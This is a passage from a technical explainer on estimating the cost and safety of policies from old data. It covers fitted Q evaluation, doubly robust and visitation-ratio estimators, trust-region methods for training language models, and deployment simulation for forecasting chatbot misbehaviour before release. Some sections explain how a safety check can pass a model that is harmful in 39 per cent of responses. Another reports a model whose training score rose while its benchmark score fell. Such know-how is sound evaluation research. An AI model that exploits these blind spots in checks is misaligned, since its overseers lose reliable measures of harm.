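Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The average is over the next states s′ that can follow s and a, and their probabilities depend only on the environment, not on the data policy. A critic therefore needs no importance weights and can learn from a mix of transitions from several policies, even unknown ones. The target policy affects the average only through V(s′), and its action probabilities are known.

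### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turn the equation into a simple procedure, fitted Q evaluation (FQE):

1. Start with a guess Q₀, such as zero everywhere.
2. Label every recorded transition with C(s, a) + γ Σ_a′ π′(a′ | s′) Q_{k−1}(s′, a′), the recorded cost plus the previous function's prediction for the next state.
3. Fit a new function Q_k that predicts the labels from s and a, using least-squares regression.
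4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the final predictions over the starting states and the target policy's actions there.

If the same action can lead to different next states, its labels will differ, but least-squares regression estimates their average, which the Bellman equation requires. FQE doesn't need the second network that DualDICE used to avoid squaring a noisy average, because step 3 keeps the previous function fixed.

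In the three-state example, the critic can be a table with one entry for each state and action. For the target policy with boldness 0.3, the entries start at zero and change as follows.

| State and action | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed, either action | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 10 |
| Exposed, bold | 0 | 0.9 | 1.71 | 9 |
| Exposed, careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.28 |
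| Normal, bold | 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 4.50 |
| Normal, careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.28 |

The first iteration learns only the immediate cost of being harmed. In the second, a bold step from the exposed state gets the label 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, a bold step from the normal state leads to the exposed state, where the target policy takes a bold step with probability 0.3, so the label for the step from normal is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.243.

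After three iterations, the predicted cost from normal is 0.3 × 0.243 = 0.073, which is the target policy's expected cost over its first three steps. The prediction reaches 3.60 after 50 iterations and converges to 3.65, or 0.365 in normalised terms. Stopping too early makes a policy look safer than it is, at least when the initial guess is zero.

### Learning a policy under constraints

Le and colleagues use FQE inside an algorithm that looks for the best policy within its cost limits, using only a fixed dataset. With one constraint, the algorithm works with the Lagrangian

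L(π, λ) = −J(π) + λ (J_C(π) − κ),

where λ is the price of cost, between 0 and a chosen maximum B. It alternates between a policy that makes L small and a price that makes L large:

1. For the current λ, find the best policy for the penalised reward R − λC. Fitted Q iteration does this. It works like FQE, except that each label assumes the best action in the next state instead of the target policy's.
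2. Run FQE on the new policy twice, once for its reward and once for its cost. The function from step 1 can't supply the cost because it predicts only the penalised total.
3. Raise λ if the estimated cost is above κ and lower it if the cost is below. (The printed pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would lower the price of a broken constraint.)
4. Combine all the policies so far into a mixture, which picks one of them at random at the start of each run. Stop if the mixture is close enough to optimal.

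The algorithm compares the largest L that any allowed Lagrange multiplier gives for the mixture with the smallest L that any policy achieves at the average multiplier. It stops when the gap is at most ω.

A small gap also limits the mixture's cost. Suppose the mixture exceeds the limit by v. At the price B, its L is −J(mixture) + Bv. The best policy π* within the limit has an L of at most −J(π*) at any price, so the smallest L cannot be higher than that. A gap of at most ω therefore gives

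v ≤ ( J(mixture) − J(π*) + ω ) / B.

Apart from the small ω, the mixture can exceed the limit only if it earns more reward than π*, and a large B keeps any violation small. This bound applies to the average over the mixture, so individual policies in it may still break the limit.

#### The guarantee

All of this assumes exact costs, but the algorithm only has FQE's estimates. Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, FQE's error after K iterations is at most

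√γ/(1−γ)^{3/2} × [ √M (2d + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} C_max/√(1−γ) ].

Here ε is the regression's sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n transitions, and C_max bounds the cost. The last term falls quickly with more iterations.

The main assumptions concern the remaining two quantities, M and d. M measures coverage by comparing the data with the states and actions that any sequence of policies could reach at each future step, and it must be finite. The inherent Bellman error, d, measures how badly the chosen class of functions can fail to represent the labels computed from one of its own members. The guarantee for the whole algorithm assumes that d is zero and adds the rest of FQE's error to the amount by which the cost could exceed its limit.

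These assumptions are hard to check. Le and colleagues say that the inherent Bellman error can't be estimated in general, and M depends on the unknown environment. In the three-state example, M is about 144 because some policy could be certain to reach a state-action pair that makes up only 0.7 per cent of the data. The bound then multiplies ε by about 360. An ε of 0.01 would allow an error of 3.6, almost as large as the true cost of 3.65. Like CPO's bound, this one is too loose to use as a safety margin.

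#### Navigation and driving

Le and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to a goal while avoiding holes. The dataset had 5,000 trajectories from a policy that mixed random actions with good ones. Falling into a hole had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1, about 75 per cent of the data policy's cost. The learned policies always met the limit when the researchers ran them, and their performance approached that of an agent trained by trial and error without the constraint. But the task hardly tests the trade-off between reward and safety, because falling into a hole ends the run, so avoiding holes also helps the agent reach the goal.

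Car racing was a harder test, with images as states, 12 combinations of steering, acceleration and braking as actions, and a dataset of about 94,000 transitions. One constraint limited braking and another limited the distance from the centre of the lane, both to 75 per cent of the values for an agent trained only to drive fast. The algorithm broke the braking limit in its first few rounds, then met both limits while driving about as well as the unconstrained agent. Only about 10 per cent of the policies produced by a grid of fixed penalties met both limits.

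They then compared FQE's cost estimates with those of other methods, using between 10 and 100 per cent of each dataset and 30 trials per size. FQE was about as accurate as the best alternatives on FrozenLake and much more accurate on car racing. Per-decision importance weighting typically estimated the car's cost as zero, because the target policy was deterministic and the recorded actions almost never matched it throughout a long run. Such an error is dangerous because it can make an unsafe policy appear to meet its safety constraint.

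The comparison with doubly robust estimators, which combine weights and predictions, was less fair. Le and colleagues gave these estimators predictions from a learned model of the car's dynamics, which they report could not predict well more than a few steps ahead. As they point out, FQE's own critic could have supplied the predictions. The result is therefore good evidence that FQE outperforms that model, but not that it outperforms doubly robust estimation in general.

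### How errors spread

For any critic Q̂, accurate or not, define the residual

ρ(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[V̂(s′)] − Q̂(s, a),

the amount by which its prediction fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. If we add up the residuals along the target policy's trajectories, the predictions cancel in pairs, just as they did for advantages. This leaves

J_C(π′) = Ĵ + 1/(1−γ) × Σ_s Σ_a d^π′(s, a) ρ(s, a),

where Ĵ is the critic's estimate of the expected cost. A residual matters in proportion to how often the target policy visits the state and action. Regression, however, works hardest to reduce the residuals of states and actions that are common in the data.

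#### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the dataset in the three-state example has no bold steps from exposed. No label corrects the prediction for that step, so its value q is whatever the regression extrapolates. FQE uses q in the labels for steps that lead to exposed, and the predictions for those steps affect the labels for earlier ones. The final estimate of the expected cost is 0.405q. The correct q is 9, which gives an expected cost of 3.65. But this dataset contains no harm, so a critic that starts near zero will probably predict a q near zero and make the policy appear safe.

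*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this extrapolation error, and warns that a prediction can be arbitrarily bad without enough data near the target policy's action. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how it spreads. Using one prediction to train another is known as bootstrapping, and in Q-learning it gives

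error_k(s, a) ≤ new error_k(s, a) + γ × max_a′ E[error_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

The latest regression introduces the new error, and the other term carries old errors back one step. Kumar and colleagues showed this effect by training a standard algorithm on expert data for a simulated running robot. The predicted values were enormous and positive, but the actual returns were negative. Adding data did not solve the problem.

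Their experiment also involved choosing actions by their predicted values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking a maximum over actions tends to select those with overestimated rewards, including actions missing from the data. FQE doesn't take this maximum because its target policy is fixed, so errors of opposite sign can partly cancel. Fitted Q iteration does choose actions by their predicted values, and with costs it favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

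Kumar and colleagues' remedy, BEAR, chooses only among actions that the data policy takes reasonably often. Unlike a trust region, it lets the new policy take those actions with very different probabilities. If a boldness of 0.1 in the data policy counts as reasonably often, the new policy could be bold all the time. BEAR's restriction prevents predictions for unseen actions, but does not by itself make the policy safe.

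#### Functions that cannot represent the cost

A critic can also fail on data that contain every relevant transition. Suppose it cannot distinguish the normal state from the exposed state, so it must give both the same predictions. For a bold step, it then averages the labels from the two states. If the data contain transitions in proportion to the data policy's visitation, 8 per cent of these bold steps start from exposed, compared with 21 per cent under the target policy. The critic therefore gives too little weight to the dangerous steps, and even with more data its estimate of the normalised cost would stay at 0.182, half the true value of 0.365.

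FQE can fail even if the class of functions contains the true Q. Suppose there are two states, A and B, where A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and neither has a cost. A critic with a single parameter θ predicts a cost of θ in A and 2θ in B, so θ = 0 is correct. But if all the data come from A and the discount factor is 0.9, each regression multiplies θ by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and any initial error grows without limit. The same happens whenever more than a third of the data come from A.

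The usual way to rule this out is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the class can represent the average labels computed from any of its members. This is the case d = 0 in Le and colleagues' bound. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) notes that a class can represent the true Q without being complete. Its method doesn't need completeness for runs of fixed length, because it uses whole trajectories and assumes that value functions are linear. According to van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, a larger class can be further from complete, because it must also represent the labels that its additional functions produce.

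Van der Laan and Kallus trace the problem to the regression. Repeated Bellman updates shrink the average error over the target policy's visitation, but not necessarily over the data. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore weight each transition in the regression by a visitation ratio and leave the labels unchanged. In the two-state example, a target policy that starts in A spends 10 per cent of its discounted time there. Weighting the regression to match that visitation multiplies θ by 0.92 at each iteration instead of 1.8, so the error shrinks toward zero. In the three-state example, exact ratios would raise the coarse critic's estimate from 0.182 to 0.365, even though the critic still does not distinguish normal from exposed.

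The gain was smaller with learned ratios. Weighting reduced FQE's mean absolute error from 6.00 to 5.15 over 50 datasets from a simulated pole-balancing task, each with 25,000 transitions, and improved the estimate on 44 of them. The theory covers convex classes of functions, so it doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks.

### Correcting the critic with trajectory weights

One can also keep the critic's predictions and use importance weights to estimate their remaining error, rather than change how the critic learns. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended this idea from single decisions to whole trajectories.

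For a single decision, the estimate is V̂(s) + w × (C − Q̂(s, a)), where w is the weight of the recorded action. The critic supplies a prediction, and the weighted difference between the recorded and predicted cost corrects it. In a longer run, everything that happens after the action takes the place of the single cost:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + w_t × ( C_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ).

The average of w_t Q̂(s_t, a_t) over the data policy's actions is V̂(s_t), so the critic's predictions cancel on average, leaving w_t (C_t + γD_{t+1}), which is per-decision importance sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any critic if the weights are exact and the critic was trained on other data.

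Substituting the formula into itself gives the estimate for a whole trajectory:

D₀ = V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t w₀w₁…w_t × ( C_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ).

If the critic always predicts zero, this estimator is the same as per-decision importance sampling. A good critic makes the terms in brackets small, so large weights add less error to the estimate. In the three-state example, an exact critic makes these terms zero, so every trajectory gives an estimate of exactly 0.365.

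Even the coarse critic helps. Correction raises its estimate from 0.182 to an average of 0.365. The standard deviation for one trajectory is 1.05, so 10,000 trajectories give a standard error of about 0.01. If trajectories had no length limit, an estimate that used per-decision weights alone would have infinite variance. The coarse critic avoids this because its prediction for the harmed state is exact, so weights after the first harm no longer affect the estimate.

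Since the estimate is unbiased and the trajectories are independent, the confidence bounds for weighted costs also apply to it. Jiang and Li tested this on mountain car by choosing the policy with the best lower bound on reward. They found much better policies with the doubly robust version than with importance sampling, mainly because importance sampling forced them to reject policies that differed a lot from the data policy. When they deliberately supplied candidates worse than the data policy, the doubly robust version with 5,000 trajectories was at least as safe as importance sampling.

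Even a perfect critic leaves some variance when transitions are random, because the weights still multiply the noise from each transition. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can avoid this variance when the next step may depend on the entire history. In a CMDP the next step depends only on the current state and action, so lower variance may be possible.

### Combining a critic with visitation ratios

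Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, use this to replace the product of action weights with a visitation ratio. They show that the lowest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the length of a run if the whole history can matter, but only polynomially if the current state is enough. Their estimator reaches the lower limit as the data grow.

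They treat runs of fixed length, with a separate ratio and critic for each step. *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (2021) gives the discounted version, which for costs is

estimate = Ĵ + 1/(1−γ) × E_D[ ω̂(s, a) × ( C(s, a) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s, a) ) ].

This is the earlier formula for the critic's error, except that an average over the data and an estimated ratio ω̂ replace the target policy's unknown visitation. For the coarse critic, the residual of a bold step is −0.61 from the normal state and 6.75 from the exposed state, and all other residuals are zero. With exact ratios, the correction adds 1.82 to the estimated discounted cost, raising it from 1.82 to the true value of 3.65.

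Subtracting the exact formula from the estimated one shows when the method works. If the data cover everything the target policy does, and separate data supply the critic and the ratios, the bias is

1/(1−γ) × E_D[ (ω̂(s, a) − ω(s, a)) × ρ(s, a) ].

The bias is zero if either the ratios are exact or the critic satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, no matter how inaccurate the other is. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) states the same condition. More generally, the ratios need to be right only where the critic is wrong.

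Kallus and Uehara prove that the estimate converges to the true value if either the learned critic or the learned ratios converge to theirs. Their result on precision requires both to converge, but their errors can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) for n trajectories. With 10,000 trajectories, that makes each error on the order of a tenth and their product on the order of a hundredth, the same order as ordinary sampling error. If only one component converges, the estimate may approach the true value more slowly, and a standard confidence interval can be too narrow.

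When both the critic and the ratios are wrong, the result depends on where the errors are. If every ratio in the example is 10 per cent too low, the coarse critic's estimate is 3.46, still far better than the uncorrected 1.82. If the ratios instead adjust only for the target policy's actions and not for its states, as SemiDICE's do, the correction is exactly zero and the estimate stays at 1.82, because the regression has already made the critic's residuals for bold steps average zero over the data. With worse ratios, the correction can move the estimate further from the truth.

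If the state description is incomplete, both components can be wrong at once, because the Bellman equation and the flow equation both require a complete one.

Missing actions are a problem for every version. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that reweighting cannot reconstruct states and actions that are absent from the data. If the dataset has no bold steps from the exposed state, there is no residual to correct the critic at the one step that leads to harm. A critic trained on that dataset alone could predict zero cost everywhere, match every recorded transition, and receive a correction of zero. A critic could still be right if its prediction for that step came from another source, such as a reliable physical model, but the dataset could not confirm it.

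## How far can a policy move before the old states mislead?

CPO changes the policy in small steps and relies on states reached by the old policy, while visitation ratios correct for the states the new policy would reach. The better approach depends on how quickly small differences in the two policies' actions lead to large differences in the states they reach.

In the three-state example, the data policy takes a bold step with probability 0.1. If a second policy does so with probability 0.11 and uses the same random numbers, the two choose different actions about once in a hundred steps, and 63 per cent of 100-step runs contain at least one such difference. But the probability of reaching harm within those 100 steps is only 0.068 higher under the second policy, at 0.666 compared with 0.598. Most of the differences have no lasting effect because the next careful step takes both agents to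 the normal state.

Language models are a harder case. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all earlier tokens. If two models choose different third tokens, they are in different states for the rest of the response, even if they write the same words from then on.

The main advantage of visitation ratios is that they vary less than trajectory weights when many histories lead to the same state. They lose this advantage in a language model, where each state has exactly one history. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* that a state's visitation ratio is then the product of the weights of all earlier tokens, so it compounds just as trajectory weights do.

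### Why the classical bound grows with the square of the length

Suppose a response has T tokens and earns one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, without discounting. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities in any state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the classical bound on the surrogate's error as follows:

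1. Split the error by token. The contribution of token t is the new model's average advantage over its own states at t, minus the same average over the old model's states.
2. Limit the advantage. With a reward between 0 and 1, no advantage exceeds 1 in size. The new model's average advantage in any state is therefore at most 2ε.
3. Limit the change in states. Each earlier token adds at most ε to the distance between the two distributions, so the distance at token t is at most (t−1)ε.
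4. Combine the limits. Token t contributes at most 2 × 2ε × (t−1)ε, and adding up over all tokens gives

|error| ≤ 2T(T−1)ε².

One factor of T comes from the number of tokens and the other from the growing difference in states. The factor 1/(1−γ)² in CPO's bound has the same origin. If δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, Pinsker's inequality gives ε² ≤ δ/2, and the bound becomes T(T−1)δ.

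### Why new samples already come from a different model

CPO avoids large shifts by running each new policy to collect fresh data. Language-model training also does this, but the model that generates the responses always differs slightly from the model being trained. Li and colleagues describe three reasons for this difference.

First, samples become stale. Large systems generate responses and update the model in parallel, so a response may come from a version several updates old. Trainers also reuse each batch. For example, Cai and colleagues make eight updates from every 1,024 responses.

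The second is numerical. Developers usually generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with a separate system, such as Megatron. The two systems add up numbers in different orders and round them differently, so their token probabilities differ slightly even when the parameters are identical.

The third affects mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only the highest-scoring few for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token has a probability of 0.9 in one system and about 0.001 in the other.

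### Tighter bounds

In Li and colleagues' main example, a response has 4,096 tokens and the KL divergence at each token is at most 0.0001. The classical bound on the error is 1,677, even though the reward cannot exceed 1.

They tighten it mainly by improving step 3. KL divergences add up along a response, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over states at token t is at most (t−1)δ. Converting this sum to total variation, instead of converting each term before adding, gives a distance of at most √((t−1)δ/2), which grows only with the square root of t. The total is then about (4/3)T^(3/2)δ, or 35.0 in the example.

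Another bound uses D, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses. The states at any token can differ by at most √(D/2), so the total is at most 2T√(δD). With D = 0.01 this is 8.2. If we also know that the total variation distance is at most 0.005 at each token and 0.05 for complete responses, the bound falls to 4.1.

| Bound | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens | Below 1 for responses shorter than about |
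|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 100 tokens |
| Per-token KL only | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 380 tokens |
| Per-token and whole-response KL | T | 8.2 | 500 tokens |
| Per-token and whole-response total variation | T | 4.1 | 1,000 tokens |

The last two rows hold the whole-response distance fixed as the length changes, and a limit on each token is not enough to ensure that. If every token had a KL divergence of 0.0001, D would be 0.41 and the third bound would be 52, worse than the second. The value of 8.2 assumes that the average token's KL divergence is about 1/40 of the worst token's.

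Li and colleagues say that their method gives the first "non-vacuous" guarantees of improvement for long responses, but their example does not support this. The surrogate would have to predict a reward gain of more than 4.1 to guarantee an improvement, and no real gain can exceed 1. At 4,096 tokens, the bound that uses only the per-token KL divergence falls below 1 when that divergence is under about 0.000003. Another bound, which replaces the largest difference between the models with the average difference at each position, could be informative if few tokens differ, but its value in the example is 24.7.

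The same assumptions give a much simpler and stronger guarantee for a safety check. If the total variation distance between the old and new models' distributions over complete responses is 0.05, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.05. Using the old model's uncorrected average cost therefore gives a shift error of at most 0.05, while the guaranteed bound on the surrogate's error is 4.1. If only the per-token KL limit is known, the uncorrected average is still off by at most √(Tδ/2), or 0.45.

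The surrogate is still likely to be more accurate for small changes, because it is correct to first order. Li and colleagues need a bound on its error because they want to show that an update raises the reward, and a limit on the size of a change doesn't determine its direction. A safety check only requires a bound on how much the cost could rise.

### A loose bound and a large error

The surrogate's actual error can be far smaller than the bound of 1,677. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the agent reaches harm within 100 steps and 0 otherwise. For the policies with boldness 0.1 and 0.11, the surrogate gives 0.669 and the true value is 0.666, an error of 0.003, while the classical bound is 1.98. Over 4,096 steps, both policies are almost certain to reach harm, so the surrogate's error is practically zero, but the bound is about 3,355.

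Small changes can also produce large errors. Suppose a 4,096-token response is harmful only if the model makes a certain kind of rare choice at least five times, as it might in a multi-step attack. Suppose also that training raises the probability of that choice from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at every token.

| | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|
| Old model | 0.00007 |
| Surrogate's estimate for the new model | 0.003 |
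| New model | 0.39 |

The total variation distance at each token is only 0.0009. The surrogate fails because it extrapolates linearly from the old model, while the probability of making five rare choices at first grows roughly as the fifth power of the probability of making one. With a limit of 1 per cent, the surrogate would pass a model that causes harm in 39 per cent of its responses. Reweighting the old model's responses could correct the estimate in principle, but only about one in 15,000 of them is harmful.

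How far a policy can safely move therefore depends on both the size of the change at each step and the number of unusual steps needed to cause the harm. The general bounds assume the worst case, so they cover both examples but are very loose for the first.

### Leaving out whole responses

PPO, the usual method for training language models, limits policy changes by clipping. If an update has already moved a token's weight beyond a set range in the direction the reward favours, PPO stops pushing it further. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant, generates several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average.

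Li and colleagues argue that clipping is unsuitable for handling mismatches between software systems. Clipping does not limit a large weight on a token in a low-scoring response, so a weight caused by a numerical error can produce a huge update. Ignoring the token removes that update, but the two models differ as much as before, so the assumptions behind the bound still fail.

Trust region masking drops a whole response from the update if the KL divergence between the sampling and training systems' token probabilities exceeds a threshold δ at any position. The sampling system stores its probabilities for every possible token, so the training system can compare them with its own and calculate the exact divergence at each position.

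The error bound applies only if the divergence is below δ in every state the model could reach. Masking removes a response only when this condition is false, so the bound does not apply whenever masking has any effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe masking as a test of the condition and a way to reduce noise. They recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70 per cent, although even one rejected response disproves the condition.

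They also give a bound that does not need the condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain. Rejecting 30 per cent of responses lowers the guaranteed gain by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, before any other errors are subtracted.

Masking also removes a larger share of long responses than of short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking keeps 99 per cent of 100-token responses but only 66 per cent of those with 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues propose variants that reduce this bias by averaging the differences over the response. Dropping responses can also distort cost estimates, because the responses with the largest changes may be the harmful ones, and the average cost of the rest could then be far too low.

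Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, using vLLM to generate responses and different software to train. Clipping led to a larger mismatch and lower scores than weighting each token without clipping. Training was stable when they masked responses with a maximum KL divergence above 0.05, or with an average above 0.001. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for the average failed separately but worked together. The training curves show that masking helped in this setting, but not how reliably it would help in others. The 0.05 threshold is 500 times the divergence in their numerical example, so the bounds cannot explain the stability.

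### A better measure of the change

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also criticises clipping, but for measuring the wrong thing. The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |w − 1| over tokens drawn from the old model, where w is a token's weight. PPO uses w for only the one token in the response, which gives a very noisy estimate of that average.

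A token's weight, its new probability divided by its old one, is a noisy measure of how far the policy has moved, and it exaggerates changes to rare tokens relative to common ones. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a weight of 100, which PPO clips, although the probability changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a weight of about 0.81, which PPO typically allows, although the probability changes by 19 percentage points.

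Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) uses an estimate of the distance between the old and new policies. In the simplest version, the estimate is the absolute change in the probability of the recorded token. DPPO blocks an update if this change is above a threshold and the update would increase it. Like PPO, it uses the states in the sampled responses and does not correct for how they differ from the states the new policy would visit.

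Qi and colleagues first tested several methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so stable training should reach 100 per cent. Without a trust region, the mismatch between the sampling and training systems grew until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect scores.

The trust region had to be centred on the probabilities the sampling system had used. Some training software recalculates the old model's probabilities and measures the change from those instead. When Qi and colleagues made DPPO use the recalculated probabilities and altered nothing else, its performance collapsed too.

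They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the method without a trust region. It was enough to block an update when the response was badly scored and the recorded token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. These harmful updates made up at most 0.5 per cent of the total. The result supports Li and colleagues' emphasis on the largest change instead of the average one, since such rare updates would barely change an average over all tokens.

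In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached better final results. GRPO collapsed in one of the five, and a method without a trust region collapsed in another. The theory does not explain this success either. Most of the large runs with the total variation version used a threshold of 0.2. For the longest responses, which had 16,384 tokens, a per-token distance of 0.2 would make the classical bound about 21 million.

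Qi and colleagues also trained a model on a learned measure of response quality. With DPPO, the model's score rose from 51.3 after 150 steps to 70.3 after 450, but the later versions scored lower on an independent benchmark. As with CPO's faulty cost estimates, the trust region did not protect against errors in the training measure.

### Correcting for earlier tokens

Like CPO's surrogate, the usual language-model methods weight each token only by its own change in probability. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives an example in which this fails. A response starts with token c or token b, and after c the old and new models always generate h. The weight of h is therefore 1, even if the old model often starts with c and the new model almost never does, because the weight ignores the change in how often c comes first. SemiDICE's cost estimates have the same flaw.

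The exact correction for a token at position t is its per-decision importance weight, w₁w₂…w_t. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derived this before Cai and colleagues did. The first paper reports that single-token weights often work when the two models are close, but can lead to unstable training or collapse when they are not.

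The difficulty is again variance. If the logarithms of the per-token weights are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², Cai and colleagues show that the variance of the product of the weights over t tokens is e^(tσ²) − 1. Under the same assumptions, the per-token KL divergence is σ²/2. For 10,000 responses of 4,096 tokens each, a divergence of 0.0001 gives a usable effective sample size of about 4,400, but a divergence of 0.001 gives less than three. Real weights can be much less regular, especially when a mixture-of-experts model switches experts.

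Cai and colleagues therefore replace the product w₁w₂…w_t with the geometric mean of its factors, (w₁w₂…w_t)^(1/t). The variance of this mean falls as the response gets longer, so they also narrow the clipping range, from 0.2 at the first token to about 0.0003 at the end.

The geometric mean is far from the exact correction. If each of the first 1,000 weights is 1.001, the new model is 2.7 times as likely to write that sequence, but the geometric mean is only 1.001. With the paper's settings and a maximum of 20,000 tokens, a well-scored sequence of 1,000 tokens could become about 200 times as likely before clipping begins. The method therefore mostly limits the average change along a response and corrects very little of the difference in states.

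Cai and colleagues compared the method, which they call TAPO, with ten others by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and programming. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks in each field. GSPO uses one geometric mean for the whole response, and RIPO is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

| Method | Unit of correction | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token | 27.7 | 52.4 |
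| GSPO | Whole response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | Each token | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| RIPO | Each token | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| TAPO | All tokens so far | 41.0 | 58.6 |

TAPO's mathematics score is 48 per cent higher than GRPO's, but RIPO, which does not correct for earlier tokens, achieves nearly all of that gain. TAPO leads RIPO by 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in programming, and RIPO scored higher on two of four mathematics benchmarks. The researchers reported each method's best checkpoint and ran the other methods with their default settings. They averaged eight evaluations of each benchmark, which reduces noise in the scores but does not show how much they would vary between training runs. On smaller models, TAPO led RIPO by 0.3 points with 1.7 billion parameters and by 1.2 with 4 billion.

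The more informative test compared versions of the correction. Training was highly unstable with the exact product and still eventually collapsed when very large weights were removed, but it was stable with the geometric mean. TAPO also collapsed without clipping, so it still relies on a trust region. The experiments show that the whole history of a response is useful for deciding how far to trust an update, but they do not show that an accurate correction for the change in states is practical at this length.

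### From reward to cost

All these experiments measure reward, mostly the share of problems a model solves. None tests whether a model meets a safety constraint. Stable training is weak evidence that it does, since a model can keep improving at mathematics while a rare kind of harm becomes more common.

Much of the mathematics also applies to costs. Li and colleagues' error bounds require only that the outcome have a known range. They limit errors in both directions, so the true cost is at most the surrogate cost plus the bound. For a cost between 0 and C_max, one multiplies the bound by C_max. The exact correction for earlier tokens stays the same.

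The guarantee that reward improves does not cover cost. Clipping and DPPO's mask also depend on whether a response had high or low reward, so they do not specifically prevent changes that raise the cost. A useful margin for cost may have to be very small. To guarantee that the share of harmful responses rises by no more than one percentage point, the simple bound requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002, measured over complete responses. This is one-fiftieth of the value Li and colleagues assume in their example.

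When the harm is only in the text, developers can instead test responses generated by the new model, as HC-RLHF's safety test does. Deployment simulation does this with conversations from an earlier model, so the new model writes the whole response but the context before it still comes from the earlier model.

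## Testing a new language model on an earlier model's conversations

A developer about to release a new version of a chatbot already has millions of conversations that show how people use the product, but the replies in them come from the old version. OpenAI's deployment simulation keeps each conversation and replaces only the last reply with one from the new model. It therefore combines old states (the conversations up to the last reply) with new actions (the new model's replies). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

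### From old conversations to a forecast

Here the state is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, which this section calls the context. The action is the model's whole reply. The earlier model, Y, is the data policy, and the candidate for release, X, is the target policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep everything up to each sampled message and delete the rest.
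2. Have X write the next reply to each context, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another language model apply it to the replies. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to X's real conversations and compare the results.

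For misbehaviour c, the forecast from n contexts is

forecast = (1/n) Σ_i g_c(h_i, y_i),

where h_i is a context from Y's conversations, y_i is X's reply to it, and g_c is 1 if the grader finds the misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. On average, this equals

Σ_h D_Y(h) × p_c(h),

where D_Y(h) is the share of context h among Y's conversations and p_c(h) is the probability that X misbehaves in that context. The true rate after release has the same form, with X's own contexts, D_X, in place of D_Y. As in HC-RLHF's safety test, the estimate needs no importance weights, because the candidate writes the replies itself.

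The shift error comes entirely from the difference between D_Y and D_X. Even a small difference can matter, because most kinds of misbehaviour are rare. Suppose one in a thousand conversations after the release is a new kind of conversation, and X misbehaves in a tenth of them. This adds 10 cases per 100,000 replies, more than the total observed rate for five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study.

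### The example with a different cost

So far, the cost in the three-state example has depended only on the state, so new actions in old states would not change the estimate. Grading replies is more like assigning a cost of 1 to each bold step in the exposed state and 0 to everything else.

| Estimate | Normalised cost |
|---|---|
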